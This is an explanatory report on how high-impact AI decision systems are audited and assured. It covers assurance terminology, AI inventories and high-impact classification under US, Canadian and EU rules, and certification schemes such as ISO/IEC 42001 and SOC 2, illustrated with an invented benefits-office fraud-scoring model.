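# Assuring and auditing high-impact AI decision systems, and measuring how well they are governed

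## What auditing an AI decision system means

An AI decision system consists of software that uses a learned or statistical model to make or inform decisions about a person or organisation, and the people and rules around that software. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, banks to score borrowers, hospitals to prioritise patients for care, and public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate. A system is high-impact if it can seriously affect someone's rights, safety, money or access to services. Auditing a system means independently examining evidence about it against stated criteria and reporting the findings.

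The example from here on is an invented benefits office that receives 60,000 claims a year. A model scores each claim by how closely it resembles past claims that proved wrong, and every claim that scores above a threshold goes to a caseworker. The model flags 6,000 claims, one in ten. Caseworkers stop payment on 3,000 of them, and the other 3,000 claimants keep their money. No caseworker reviews the remaining 54,000 claims.

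To find out whether this invented office treats claimants properly, an auditor would need to examine the model together with its data, threshold, staff, rules and appeals. The model learned from past investigations, so if investigators used to concentrate on one district, claims from that district may score high. Managers choose the threshold, and if they lowered it, the same model might flag 9,000 claims for the same staff to look at. A caseworker with ten minutes per file will probably rely on the score more than one with an hour. The office's rules determine whether payment stops before or after the claimant has had a chance to reply, and its appeals procedure determines how long a mistaken stop lasts. Any of these can change who loses money, and testing the model alone would not reveal most of them.

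Since the 1960s, aviation engineers have followed the rule that a fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a case where this practice broke down. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An update to the control software had gone into service without adequate review of how it fitted the rest of the aircraft, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors. AI auditing mostly falls short of the aerospace rule. The paper cites a count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Its own review started from 4,259 documents and ended with 58 that treat the joining of components as central to an audit. About two-thirds of the 58 propose an approach rather than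 apply an existing one, and only about three concern public services. The database searches ended in November 2024, so auditing research may have improved since.

### Evaluation, assessment, audit, assurance and certification

People in the field use these words loosely, and an organisation that orders "an audit" can receive very different things.

An evaluation measures how a system behaves, for instance how often it flags a claim that turns out to be correct. It doesn't require an outside evaluator or a pass mark. "Assessment" is a broader term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading AI companies, uses it for any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of a system or its developer. An audit is stricter. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, defines it as a systematic, independent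 and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far that evidence meets the criteria. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the ISO/IEC common vocabulary for testing and certification, makes explicit that the criteria must exist before the audit begins.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and given to someone who relies on it. The fullest account comes from accountancy, in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It governs work in which accountants examine things other than past accounts, such as emissions figures or compliance with a law. The IAASB treats an audit as one way of producing assurance, and consulting as a separate service.

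*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws the line differently. It reserves "audit" for an examination of outcomes, usually punitive and carried out after deployment. Assurance also covers how people built the system, continues throughout the system's life and helps the builders improve it. This definition is meant to encourage organisations to volunteer for examination early, when problems are cheap to fix. But the accountants' usage is better for high-impact systems because it keeps the focus on the person who relies on the result. A consultant could, for example, improve the benefits office's model a good deal without giving claimants any grounds to trust it.

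Certification is narrower than assurance: an independent body states in writing that a product, process or organisation fulfils specified requirements. When the provider makes that statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Neither is a legal guarantee, and each covers only its stated scope, so a claimant would learn little about the benefits office's decisions from a certificate for how a software vendor manages its own business.

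### Three parties and a set of criteria

Under the IAASB scheme, every assurance engagement involves at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the report. For the invented office, these might be the director of benefits, an outside audit firm, and the legislature that funds the office. The practitioner can be neither the responsible party nor an intended user. The responsible party can be an intended user, but not the only one.

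An assurance engagement can involve just one organisation besides the practitioner. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, gives the example of a board that wants assurance about operations its managers run. The responsible party often also hires and pays the practitioner, which is one reason the practitioner's independence needs safeguards.

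Audits also differ in who does the measuring. If the benefits office publishes the share of its payment stops that were correct, an auditor can check that figure for material error, which accountants call an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, auditors draw a sample of stops and calculate the share themselves. Readers of the report should know which kind of engagement took place.

Criteria are the rules, standards or claims that the auditor judges the system against. They can come from a law, a contract, a published standard or the organisation's own policy. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and rules out vague expectations. "The system shall be fair" is unsuitable because two competent auditors could apply it and reach opposite conclusions. A criterion such as "A caseworker reads the claimant's reply before stopping payment"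 is reliable, since both auditors would look for the same thing.

Completeness is harder to achieve. If the office adopted the criterion that at least half of all flags should lead to a stop, it would pass, because 3,000 of its 6,000 flags did. But the criterion does not cover whether the stops were right or any of the 54,000 claims that the model did not flag, so even an honest audit against it would mislead. A lighter audit would not help, because under the IAASB's rules, criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough engagement are also unsuitable for a light one.

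### Evidence and levels of assurance

Evidence has to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error is higher, but quantity may not make up for poor quality. Suppose the auditor of the invented office wants to know whether caseworkers really examine a flagged claim before they stop payment. Three thousand files with a ticked box marked "reviewed" are weak evidence despite their number, because ticking a box takes a second. Computer logs of how long each file stayed open are better. It is better still for the auditor to watch caseworkers at work or redo the review on a sample of closed files. Under the IAASB's rules of thumb, what the auditor observes directly is usually more reliable than what someone reports, and a record made at the time is usually more reliable than a later recollection.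 Evidence from outside the organisation also tends to be more reliable, unless the source is ill-informed or biased.

No matter how good the evidence is, an auditor may still reach a clean conclusion about something that is materially wrong. Accountants call this engagement risk. Part of the risk depends on how prone the office's figures are to error and how well the office's own checks catch errors, which the auditor cannot influence. The auditor can reduce the remaining part, the chance that the audit procedures miss an error, by doing more work.

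Accountants offer two levels of assurance, which leave different amounts of engagement risk. For reasonable assurance, the auditor works out where material errors could arise, designs tests for them, and continues until the risk is acceptably low. The auditor then states a positive conclusion, such as "In our opinion, the office followed its review procedure in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor looks at the areas where an error is likely, does less testing, and investigates further only if something looks suspicious. The conclusion is then negative, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the office failed to follow its procedure." A hurried reader could think the two conclusions mean the same thing, but how much assurance the negative one gives depends on how much the auditor checked.

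The IAASB does not define reasonable or limited assurance as a percentage. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance ranges widely, from slightly more than an inconsequential increase in the reader's confidence to just below reasonable assurance. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence intended users' decisions, and this threshold is the same for both levels. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not relabel the job as limited assurance.

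An auditor's conclusion about a process usually covers only the period examined. This is a serious limitation for an AI system. The benefits office could retrain its model or change its threshold the day after the auditor leaves, and the report would then describe a system no longer in use.

AI auditors have borrowed accountants' terms but have not yet settled on an equivalent of the two levels of assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an "assurance level" as the confidence that an audit's conclusions deserve, given its scope, access and methods. The idea is similar, but in an AI report the phrase may not have the meaning accountants give it.

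### Who audits, what they audit and when

Standards bodies classify audits by the auditor's relation to what is being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. ISO/IEC also count an audit by an outside consultant as first-party if the consultant acts for the organisation and under its control, so an audit that a company advertises as "external" may still be first-party. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest as a user, as when the benefits office inspects the vendor that sold it the model. A third-party auditor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

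Standards differ on where regulators belong in this scheme. ISO/IEC list regulators that protect consumers among the organisations that represent users' interests, which makes their work second-party, while ISO's auditing guidelines class regulatory audits as third-party. The label matters less than who controls the examiner. Diakopoulos (2026) likewise argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that carries it out, and prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an evaluation rather than an audit.

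Diakopoulos also separates three objects of an audit, following earlier work by Mökander and colleagues. A governance audit examines the organisation. At the benefits office, it would cover who may change the threshold, who approves a new version of the model and who reads the complaints. A model audit tests the scoring software, typically by feeding it inputs and looking for errors or bias in the outputs. An application audit follows the system in use, from the 6,000 flags through the caseworkers' decisions to the appeals. A good result in one audit does not guarantee a good result in the others. An office with impeccable procedures can still run a poor model, and even when the model is accurate, caseworkers can ignore what claimants tell them.

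Timing limits what an auditor can find. Before deployment, the auditor of the invented office could run the model on last year's claims and see which ones it would have flagged, but could only guess how caseworkers would react to the scores. After deployment, the auditor can examine real decisions, but by then the mistakes have already hurt people. These later audits can be periodic, continuous or a response to a particular incident. Outsiders can often study a deployed system from its public behaviour, but to audit one before launch they need an invitation or a law that gives them access.

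### "High-impact" and "high-risk" in law

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, sets out which AI systems US federal agencies must scrutinise. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, civil rights, health and safety, or access to credit, jobs, housing and government services. A system can still be high-impact if a human oversees it. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on continued eligibility for benefits and the detection of fraud against government services.

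If the invented benefits office were a federal agency, its model would fall under that presumption. An official could still argue in writing that the flag is not a principal basis for stopping payment, since caseworkers investigate every flagged claim and clear half of them. A critic could reply that no one loses a payment through this process without a flag. The phrase "principal basis" leaves agencies room to decide which argument to accept.

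The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines "high-risk" as a legal category based mainly on a system's purpose. Under Article 6, the category includes AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law already requires a third-party check, as it does for many medical devices. It also includes the uses listed in Annex III, among them biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A provider may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The invented office's model, which scores individual claimants, would very probably be high-risk.

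### From findings to accountability

According to Diakopoulos, an audit produces information that other people have to understand and use before anyone is held accountable. Those people may be regulators or courts, or journalists and citizens' groups with no formal power. Suppose an auditor finds that several hundred of the invented office's 3,000 payment stops were wrong. The people affected get their money back only if the director reopens the cases, a tribunal orders repayment, or the legislature makes the office's budget depend on it.

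Kim and colleagues, drawing on work by Birhane and colleagues, write that AI audits rarely lead to accountability, partly because auditors concentrate on the model's outputs and learn too little about the organisation around it. If an auditor can show only that the scores are skewed, the office can reply that its caseworkers correct for the skew. An auditor who has also followed the flagged claims through to the payment decisions can test that reply. Weak methods also make it easier for the organisation to avoid accountability, because it can dispute how the auditor drew the sample instead of addressing the several hundred people whose payments it stopped.

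## Listing the systems and deciding which are high-impact

Auditors can examine only the systems they know about. Most schemes for governing AI therefore start with an inventory of the AI systems an organisation builds, buys or uses, from which the high-impact ones are selected for closer scrutiny. Organisations often get both steps wrong. Staff may not know that a product they bought contains AI, and the managers who decide whether a system is high-impact usually have a reason to say it isn't, because they would have to do the extra work.

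Most of the evidence comes from the US federal government. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish inventories every year, and outside auditors have since compared several of these inventories with the systems the agencies actually run.

### What an entry should contain

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides which fields agencies fill in. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), each entry describes a "use case", a particular scenario in which an agency applies AI, rather than a piece of software. This makes sense because one model can serve several purposes with different risks. If the invented benefits office used its scoring model both to flag claims and to forecast next year's workload, it would make two entries, and only flagging claims could cost a claimant money.

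Each entry on OMB's form gives the responsible office, a contact, the stage of development, the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, and the date it went into operation. It also covers who built the system, what data they used to train and test it, whether it involves personal information, and which demographic variables go into the model. One field records whether the use is high-impact. For high-impact uses that the agency has deployed, nine more fields cover safeguards. The form has no field for the model version, the threshold, or the official who can switch the system off. An organisation that expects an audit should add all three.

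Every entry also needs a permanent identifier, a code that stays the same when the name, vendor or version changes. OMB requires one and forbids agencies to reuse a retired system's code, but it lets them omit the codes from the inventories they publish. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found no such codes in the 2025 inventories of several departments, including Education, State, and Health and Human Services. Without the code, a renamed system looks to outsiders as if it had been removed and a new one added.

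OMB wants entries for AI at every stage from development to retirement, including AI embedded in other software and AI that a contractor runs for the agency. Agencies can leave out national security systems and most research. They can also report 20 everyday uses collectively, such as transcribing meetings or summarising long reports, unless a particular use is high-impact. Summarising could be high-impact if the invented office's caseworkers used it on claimants' files, because a bad summary could lead them to stop a payment.

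### Finding the systems

The easiest way to compile an inventory is to ask people what they use, but the result depends on who is asked. From 2021 to 2023 the Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and contracts, believed it had no AI to report publicly. *AI in Small Business Contracting*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the SBA had missed at least one system, a machine-learning tool it adopted in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. Officials had not asked anyone outside the office of the chief information officer. In 2024 the agency drew up an internal list of 21 uses but never published it. Officials couldn't explain why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the executive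 order.

AI is harder to find in products and services that an organisation buys. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose inventory had grown from 10 AI uses in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. The IRS had omitted the AI, including biometric identification, that its contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials said they had not known that ID.me used AI. The IRS had also omitted several contracted tools that help investigators gather online information to build criminal cases. Some of the officials responsible for these tools knew about the governance process but did not realise that it covered contracted tools. The criminal investigators also said that OMB's 2024 instructions had been unclear about commercial products and that an entry could reveal sensitive information. GAO suggested that the IRS list such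 tools briefly in the main inventory and keep the details in a separate one.

Searching procurement records can turn up systems that nobody reports. IRS procurement officials doubted that keyword searches would work well, since contracts describe the result an agency wants and may never mention AI. An official who had tried the searches, using terms from OMB's guidance, thought they were feasible, and GAO pointed out that the IRS's AI governance team could supply better terms. For the invented office, "prioritise", "score" and "match" would probably find more than "artificial intelligence". Software licences, cloud bills and security approvals are also worth searching. None of these searches will reliably catch AI that a vendor adds to an existing product through an update, so contracts should require vendors to disclose such changes.

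The IRS was sometimes slow to list even the systems it knew about. Eleven uses took one to two years or longer to appear in the inventory. In November 2022, the agency began work on a system to spot possible insider threats among users of its computers, but it did not list the system until June 2025. GAO also found at least one defect in each of 62 entries. Over a quarter of uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no record of whether the system was active or how far its development had gone.

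The IRS blamed the delays partly on changing requirements. It had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff, and officials said they preferred an entry with blank fields to no entry. A partial entry is reasonable for a first pass, because even a name and a contact show that a system exists. But they don't show whether the system is high-impact, so the organisation still has to fill in the rest.

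GAO and the IRS disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS had built a model for research into which tax returns to examine, and two other units later adopted it to select taxpayers for examination. The IRS listed all three uses as a single entry because they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries because each use has its own start date and risks, and one might be high-impact when another is not. GAO's approach is better for auditing decisions, because the three units make different decisions about different taxpayers.

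Other agencies' inventories have similar faults. GAO analysed 20 agencies' inventories from fiscal year 2022 and found that only five agencies gave comprehensive information for every use. In a separate review, GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) add steps to verify that its entries were accurate.

### Estimating what is missing

An organisation can estimate how many systems are missing from its inventory by comparing it with a second, independently compiled list. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and checking how many fish in the next catch are marked.

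In this example, the invented benefits office belongs to a department with 100 AI systems in its inventory. A procurement team that has not seen the inventory searches the department's contracts and finds 60 AI systems, 45 of which (75%) are in the inventory. If the inventory also contains 75% of the systems the search missed, the department has about 133 systems in total (100 ÷ 0.75). The two lists together name 115 different systems, so about 18 are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 119 to 147.

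The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that the search is as likely to find a system in the inventory as one that is not. A search of contracts will often violate this assumption because it can't find software that staff wrote themselves. The same figures could come from a department with 200 systems:

| | Systems that exist | In the inventory | In the procurement search | In both |
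|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 80 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Built by staff | 120 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 60 | 45 |

The formula still gives 133 systems and 75% coverage, but true coverage is only 50%. The search found 45 of the 100 systems in the inventory and 15 of the 100 outside it. The 75% is right for bought systems but doesn't measure coverage of the others. To check those, the department would need another list, perhaps from its code repositories.

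Dependence between the lists usually makes an inventory look more complete than it is, because large, well-known systems tend to appear on every list. But if the people compiling the inventory skip contracted tools because they assume procurement is tracking them, the lists overlap too little and the estimated total is too high. Missed matches have the same effect. If the department failed to recognise five of the 45 shared systems because the contracts used different names, the estimated total would rise to 150 systems and estimated coverage would fall to 67%. Giving each system a permanent identifier that also appears in its contract prevents this.

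An overall coverage figure can also hide which systems are missing. The IRS left out systems used for identity checks and criminal investigations, where a mistake can seriously harm someone. Coverage of high-impact systems is therefore worth estimating separately if the lists contain enough of them.

New York City publishes a list of its algorithmic tools but has no good measure of how complete it is. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, audited AI governance at a sample of city agencies in 2023 and followed up in 2026. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the follow-up found that the city still lacked a complete inventory, relied on agencies to report their own tools, and left some risk assessments voluntary. A city spokesperson replied that the annual report on algorithmic tools, published in March, had documented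 a record number. But a growing list can still be incomplete, particularly when agencies are adopting new tools quickly. The City Council has ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the tools and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. By late summer, City Hall had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing about the office's work.

### Three ways to classify a system

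Canada's federal government classifies systems by score. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department that plans to automate a decision, in whole or in part, to complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. Answers about risk, such as the kind of decision and whether its effects are reversible, add up to a raw impact score, while answers about precautions, such as consultation and data quality checks, add up to a mitigation score. The department deducts 15% from the raw score only if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the system's level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that.

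If the invented benefits office's system has a raw score of 56%, a mitigation score of 79% leaves it at 56%, which is Level III. A mitigation score of 80% lowers it to 47.6% (56 × 0.85), which is Level II. At Levels III and IV a human has to make the final decision, while at the two lower levels the system may decide alone. One more precaution on the form could therefore remove the requirement for a human decision, but only for a Level III system with a raw score below about 59%.

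Canada's method is appealing because outsiders can see the answers and redo the arithmetic. But the department answers the questions about its own project, which is a weakness. Adding up points also lets several mild answers offset an alarming one, such as that an effect is irreversible.

In the EU, the provider (the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market) decides whether to claim the AI Act's exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(3), the system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, do preparatory work for an assessment, or detect patterns in past decisions. A system that detects patterns must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.

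No authority has to approve the provider's conclusion in advance. As adopted in 2024, the Act required the provider to document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the documentation to national authorities on request. Authorities can overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

The exclusion for profiling would almost certainly defeat any claim by the vendor of the invented office's model that a risk score only prepares the caseworker's assessment.

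A similar argument is more likely to succeed in the United States under the "principal basis" test. Vought's memorandum states that AI can be part of a process in a sensitive area without being high-impact. An official who decides that a use on the memorandum's presumed high-impact list is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The agency must publish a summary of the reasons, as far as law and policy allow.

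Agencies have applied the test inconsistently. Brookings found that, within DHS, Immigration and Customs Enforcement labelled uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses as high-impact, while noting that the output was not the sole basis. Two Department of Justice offices gave opposite labels to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. "Principal basis" is a poor criterion by the accountants' standard that two competent people should reach the same answer.

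The test also encourages agencies to describe narrowly what a tool does. According to FedScoop, DHS said that ELITE, a Palantir tool for generating enforcement leads, was not high-impact because it produced only standardised address data. That may describe the output accurately, but the tool's effect depends on what officers do with an address, and the label doesn't require anyone to find that out.

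The government's fullest defence of a narrow reading of "high-impact" came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes an August 2026 memo advising that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM argued that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work provides the justification for the decision. It wanted to reassure agencies it considered too cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that AI could then summarise and recommend candidates, strongly influencing who gets the job, without any of the safeguards required for high-impact systems.

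OPM's argument is sound if the review is independent. But that depends on how officials behave when they are busy, and the label removes the obligation to check. An agency that wants to rely on this argument should first measure how often its reviewers depart from the AI's recommendation and how long they spend on each file. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. This test would cover many more systems, some of them trivial, but two officials applying it would probably reach the same answer.

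### What the high-impact label requires of US agencies

A US agency must apply seven minimum practices to a high-impact use:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects what to expect in the real world. An agency without access to a vendor's code can query the service or have the vendor run the agency's test data.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
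3. Monitor the deployed system for harm and for changes in the system or its context.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Invite feedback from users and the public, where appropriate, and use it.

In the language of auditing, the independent review in the second practice is first-party, since the reviewer works for the agency.

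Vought gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for each high-impact use or safely stop using the AI. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a specific system if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. A waiver requires a written assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year.

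### The 2025 federal inventory

Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105%, from a baseline of 1,757. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives a 2024 figure of roughly 2,133, which makes the increase about 69%. Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government is using. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the growth from the 2,133 baseline. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had mainly changed what it reported, not what it used.

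Agencies labelled 445 of the uses high-impact, about 12%. They put another 110 in a new category for uses that are presumed high-impact but that the agency has determined are not. Including those would have made the high-impact total about a quarter larger.

Brookings examined whether agencies had relaxed their labels since 2024. The Biden administration's categories that year were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", and the test was whether AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Because many entries lacked identifiers, Brookings matched them by agency and name, which worked for just over 1,000 uses. Of the matched uses that had one of the old labels, 175 were labeled high-impact and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said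 the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses had neither of the old labels but were now labeled high-impact.

Agencies kept the stricter label for 85% of the matched uses, so downgrades do not appear to be widespread. But the matching covers only 207 of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024. Agencies may have renamed or dropped the other 144, and the data can't show which. A downgrade is also not necessarily an evasion, because the definition changed, and some uses that significantly influenced a decision may not be a principal basis for one.

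### Missing disclosure and missing safeguards

According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in deployment lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This figure measures gaps in what agencies reported, so it doesn't show that 85% of risky federal AI runs without protection. Where an entry is incomplete, the agency may never have tested the system, may have tested it without recording the fact, or may have decided not to publish the details. The count also includes systems already in use for which an agency listed safeguards as "in process", and these probably did lack at least part of the protection. OMB had asked for the inventories by 22 December 2025, more than three months before the safeguards themselves were due.

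Friedler noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave less detail on protecting veterans in its 2025 inventory than in its 2024 one, but acknowledged that the VA may have been taking the same care and publishing less about it. Around the April deadline, the VA filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. An outsider still can't tell whether the VA had the safeguards all along, added them that spring, or only completed the form.

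Completed fields are also weak evidence that a safeguard exists. Agencies fill in seven of the nine by choosing from a list, so an agency can report that it has tested a system without giving any result. To find out, an auditor has to ask for the test report, the training records or the outcomes of appeals. The inventory helps the auditor decide where to ask first.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

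For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Some had evidently complied. The Department of Labor said it had implemented every practice and had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. Other agencies' statements did not quite match their inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its entry showed that monitoring was still in progress and nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

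Some agencies reduced the number of uses that the rules covered. The VA moved four uses from deployment to an earlier stage or retired them, and the State Department retired one that had been a pilot. These can be good outcomes, since the memorandum requires agencies to stop using AI that does not comply. Relabelling is harder to judge. The Department of Energy changed two deployed Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and did not respond to FedScoop's questions. The Environmental Protection Agency made the same change to a records management system and described its work as a routine check of risk levels. These tools may never have belonged in the high-impact category, but an agency that changes a label just as the obligations take effect should publish its reasons.

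Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The inventory categorised that tool as not high-impact, so it would not have needed a waiver.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security (DHS), and Health and Human Services had neither posted updates nor replied. A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's operations for over 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected that as an excuse because the department had known the date for a year. Agencies had also been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration. DHS posted its revised inventory in the summer, and FedScoop (2026) reported that some of the changes raised further questions.

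The SBA had identified no high-impact uses, but in September 2026 its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, disagreed. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports the finding that the agency was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans, had not listed it in the inventory, and had no process for identifying high-impact uses. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent and fraud detection is on the presumed high-impact list. The SBA accepted all six recommendations, which include collecting AI uses from across the agency and updating the inventory at least once a year.

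## Assurance through standards, certificates and conformity assessment

An organisation that has identified its high-impact systems still has to give other people reason to trust them. The vendor that sells the scoring model to the invented benefits office might offer a certificate for its management system, a declaration that the model conforms to the EU AI Act, or an accountant's report on its controls. The certificate covers how the vendor runs its AI work in general, the declaration covers this particular product, and the report covers whatever controls or claims the vendor chose to have examined. A buyer can easily mistake one for another, and none of them would show how many of the office's 3,000 payment stops were right.

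### Certifying a management system

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation directs its AI work. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers, sets objectives, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself, and corrects what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and how concerns are reported. The organisation determines which controls it needs to address its risks, and records in a "statement of applicability" why it included or omitted each one.

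A certification body then checks the documents and visits the organisation to see whether staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit every year. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) requires certifiers to use auditors who are competent in AI and to allow enough time for the size and complexity of the client's AI work. Without these requirements, a firm used to certifying office procedures could send an auditor who has never examined a model. Buyers should check that an accreditation body, which supervises certifiers, has approved the certifier specifically for ISO/IEC 42001.

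The certificate is evidence that the organisation had a working management system, within the stated scope, at the time of the audit. It doesn't establish that any model is accurate, because the standard sets no minimum accuracy. If the vendor tested its model, found that half the flags were wrong, and had senior managers accept that risk with written reasons, an auditor might have no objection. A certificate for the vendor's chatbot division also wouldn't cover the scoring model.

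### The accountant's report on controls or claims

US technology suppliers often give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any failures.

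Suppose the invented office's vendor states that nobody can change the model's threshold without approval from two managers. For a type 1 report, the accountant would confirm that the software was set up to require both approvals on 30 June. For a type 2 report, the accountant would also examine changes made from January to June. If three of 40 changes lacked the second approval, the report would list them and readers could decide how much they mattered. Readers still wouldn't know whether the threshold was sensible.

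These reports also list controls that the customer has to operate. If the vendor's security depends on the benefits office closing the accounts of staff who leave, and the office fails to close them, a clean report on the vendor gives little assurance that the system is secure.

Under the IAASB's standard, accountants can also examine a claim about the decisions themselves, such as "In 2026, no payment stopped before the claimant had 14 days to reply." A report on that claim would be more useful to claimants than a report on passwords. But the organisation usually chooses the claim and will rarely pay for a report on one it expects to fail, so readers should ask which claims were left out.

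### The EU route for a benefits or hiring system

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The EU has long applied it to toys and machinery, and the AI Act extends it to software that helps decide who gets a job or a benefit. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

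Most of the duties fall on the provider. If the invented office bought its model, the vendor is the provider and the office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. If the office's own staff built the model, the office is both provider and deployer. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the provider's duties.

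The work starts with risk management under Article 9. The provider identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and reduces them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results. The Act lets the provider decide what that pass mark is. The vendor of the benefits model might require at least 70% of flags to be correct, while a competitor might require only 50%.

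Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also take account of the place and population in which the deployer will use the system. The provider has to look for bias, especially where the system's outputs influence its future inputs. The benefits office faces this risk because its model learns from past investigations, and its flags determine which claims caseworkers investigate next.

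The provider then writes technical documentation that shows how the system meets the requirements, including those for logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. It must finish the documentation before sale and keep it available to authorities for ten years. The provider also gives the deployer instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known circumstances in which it performs worse.

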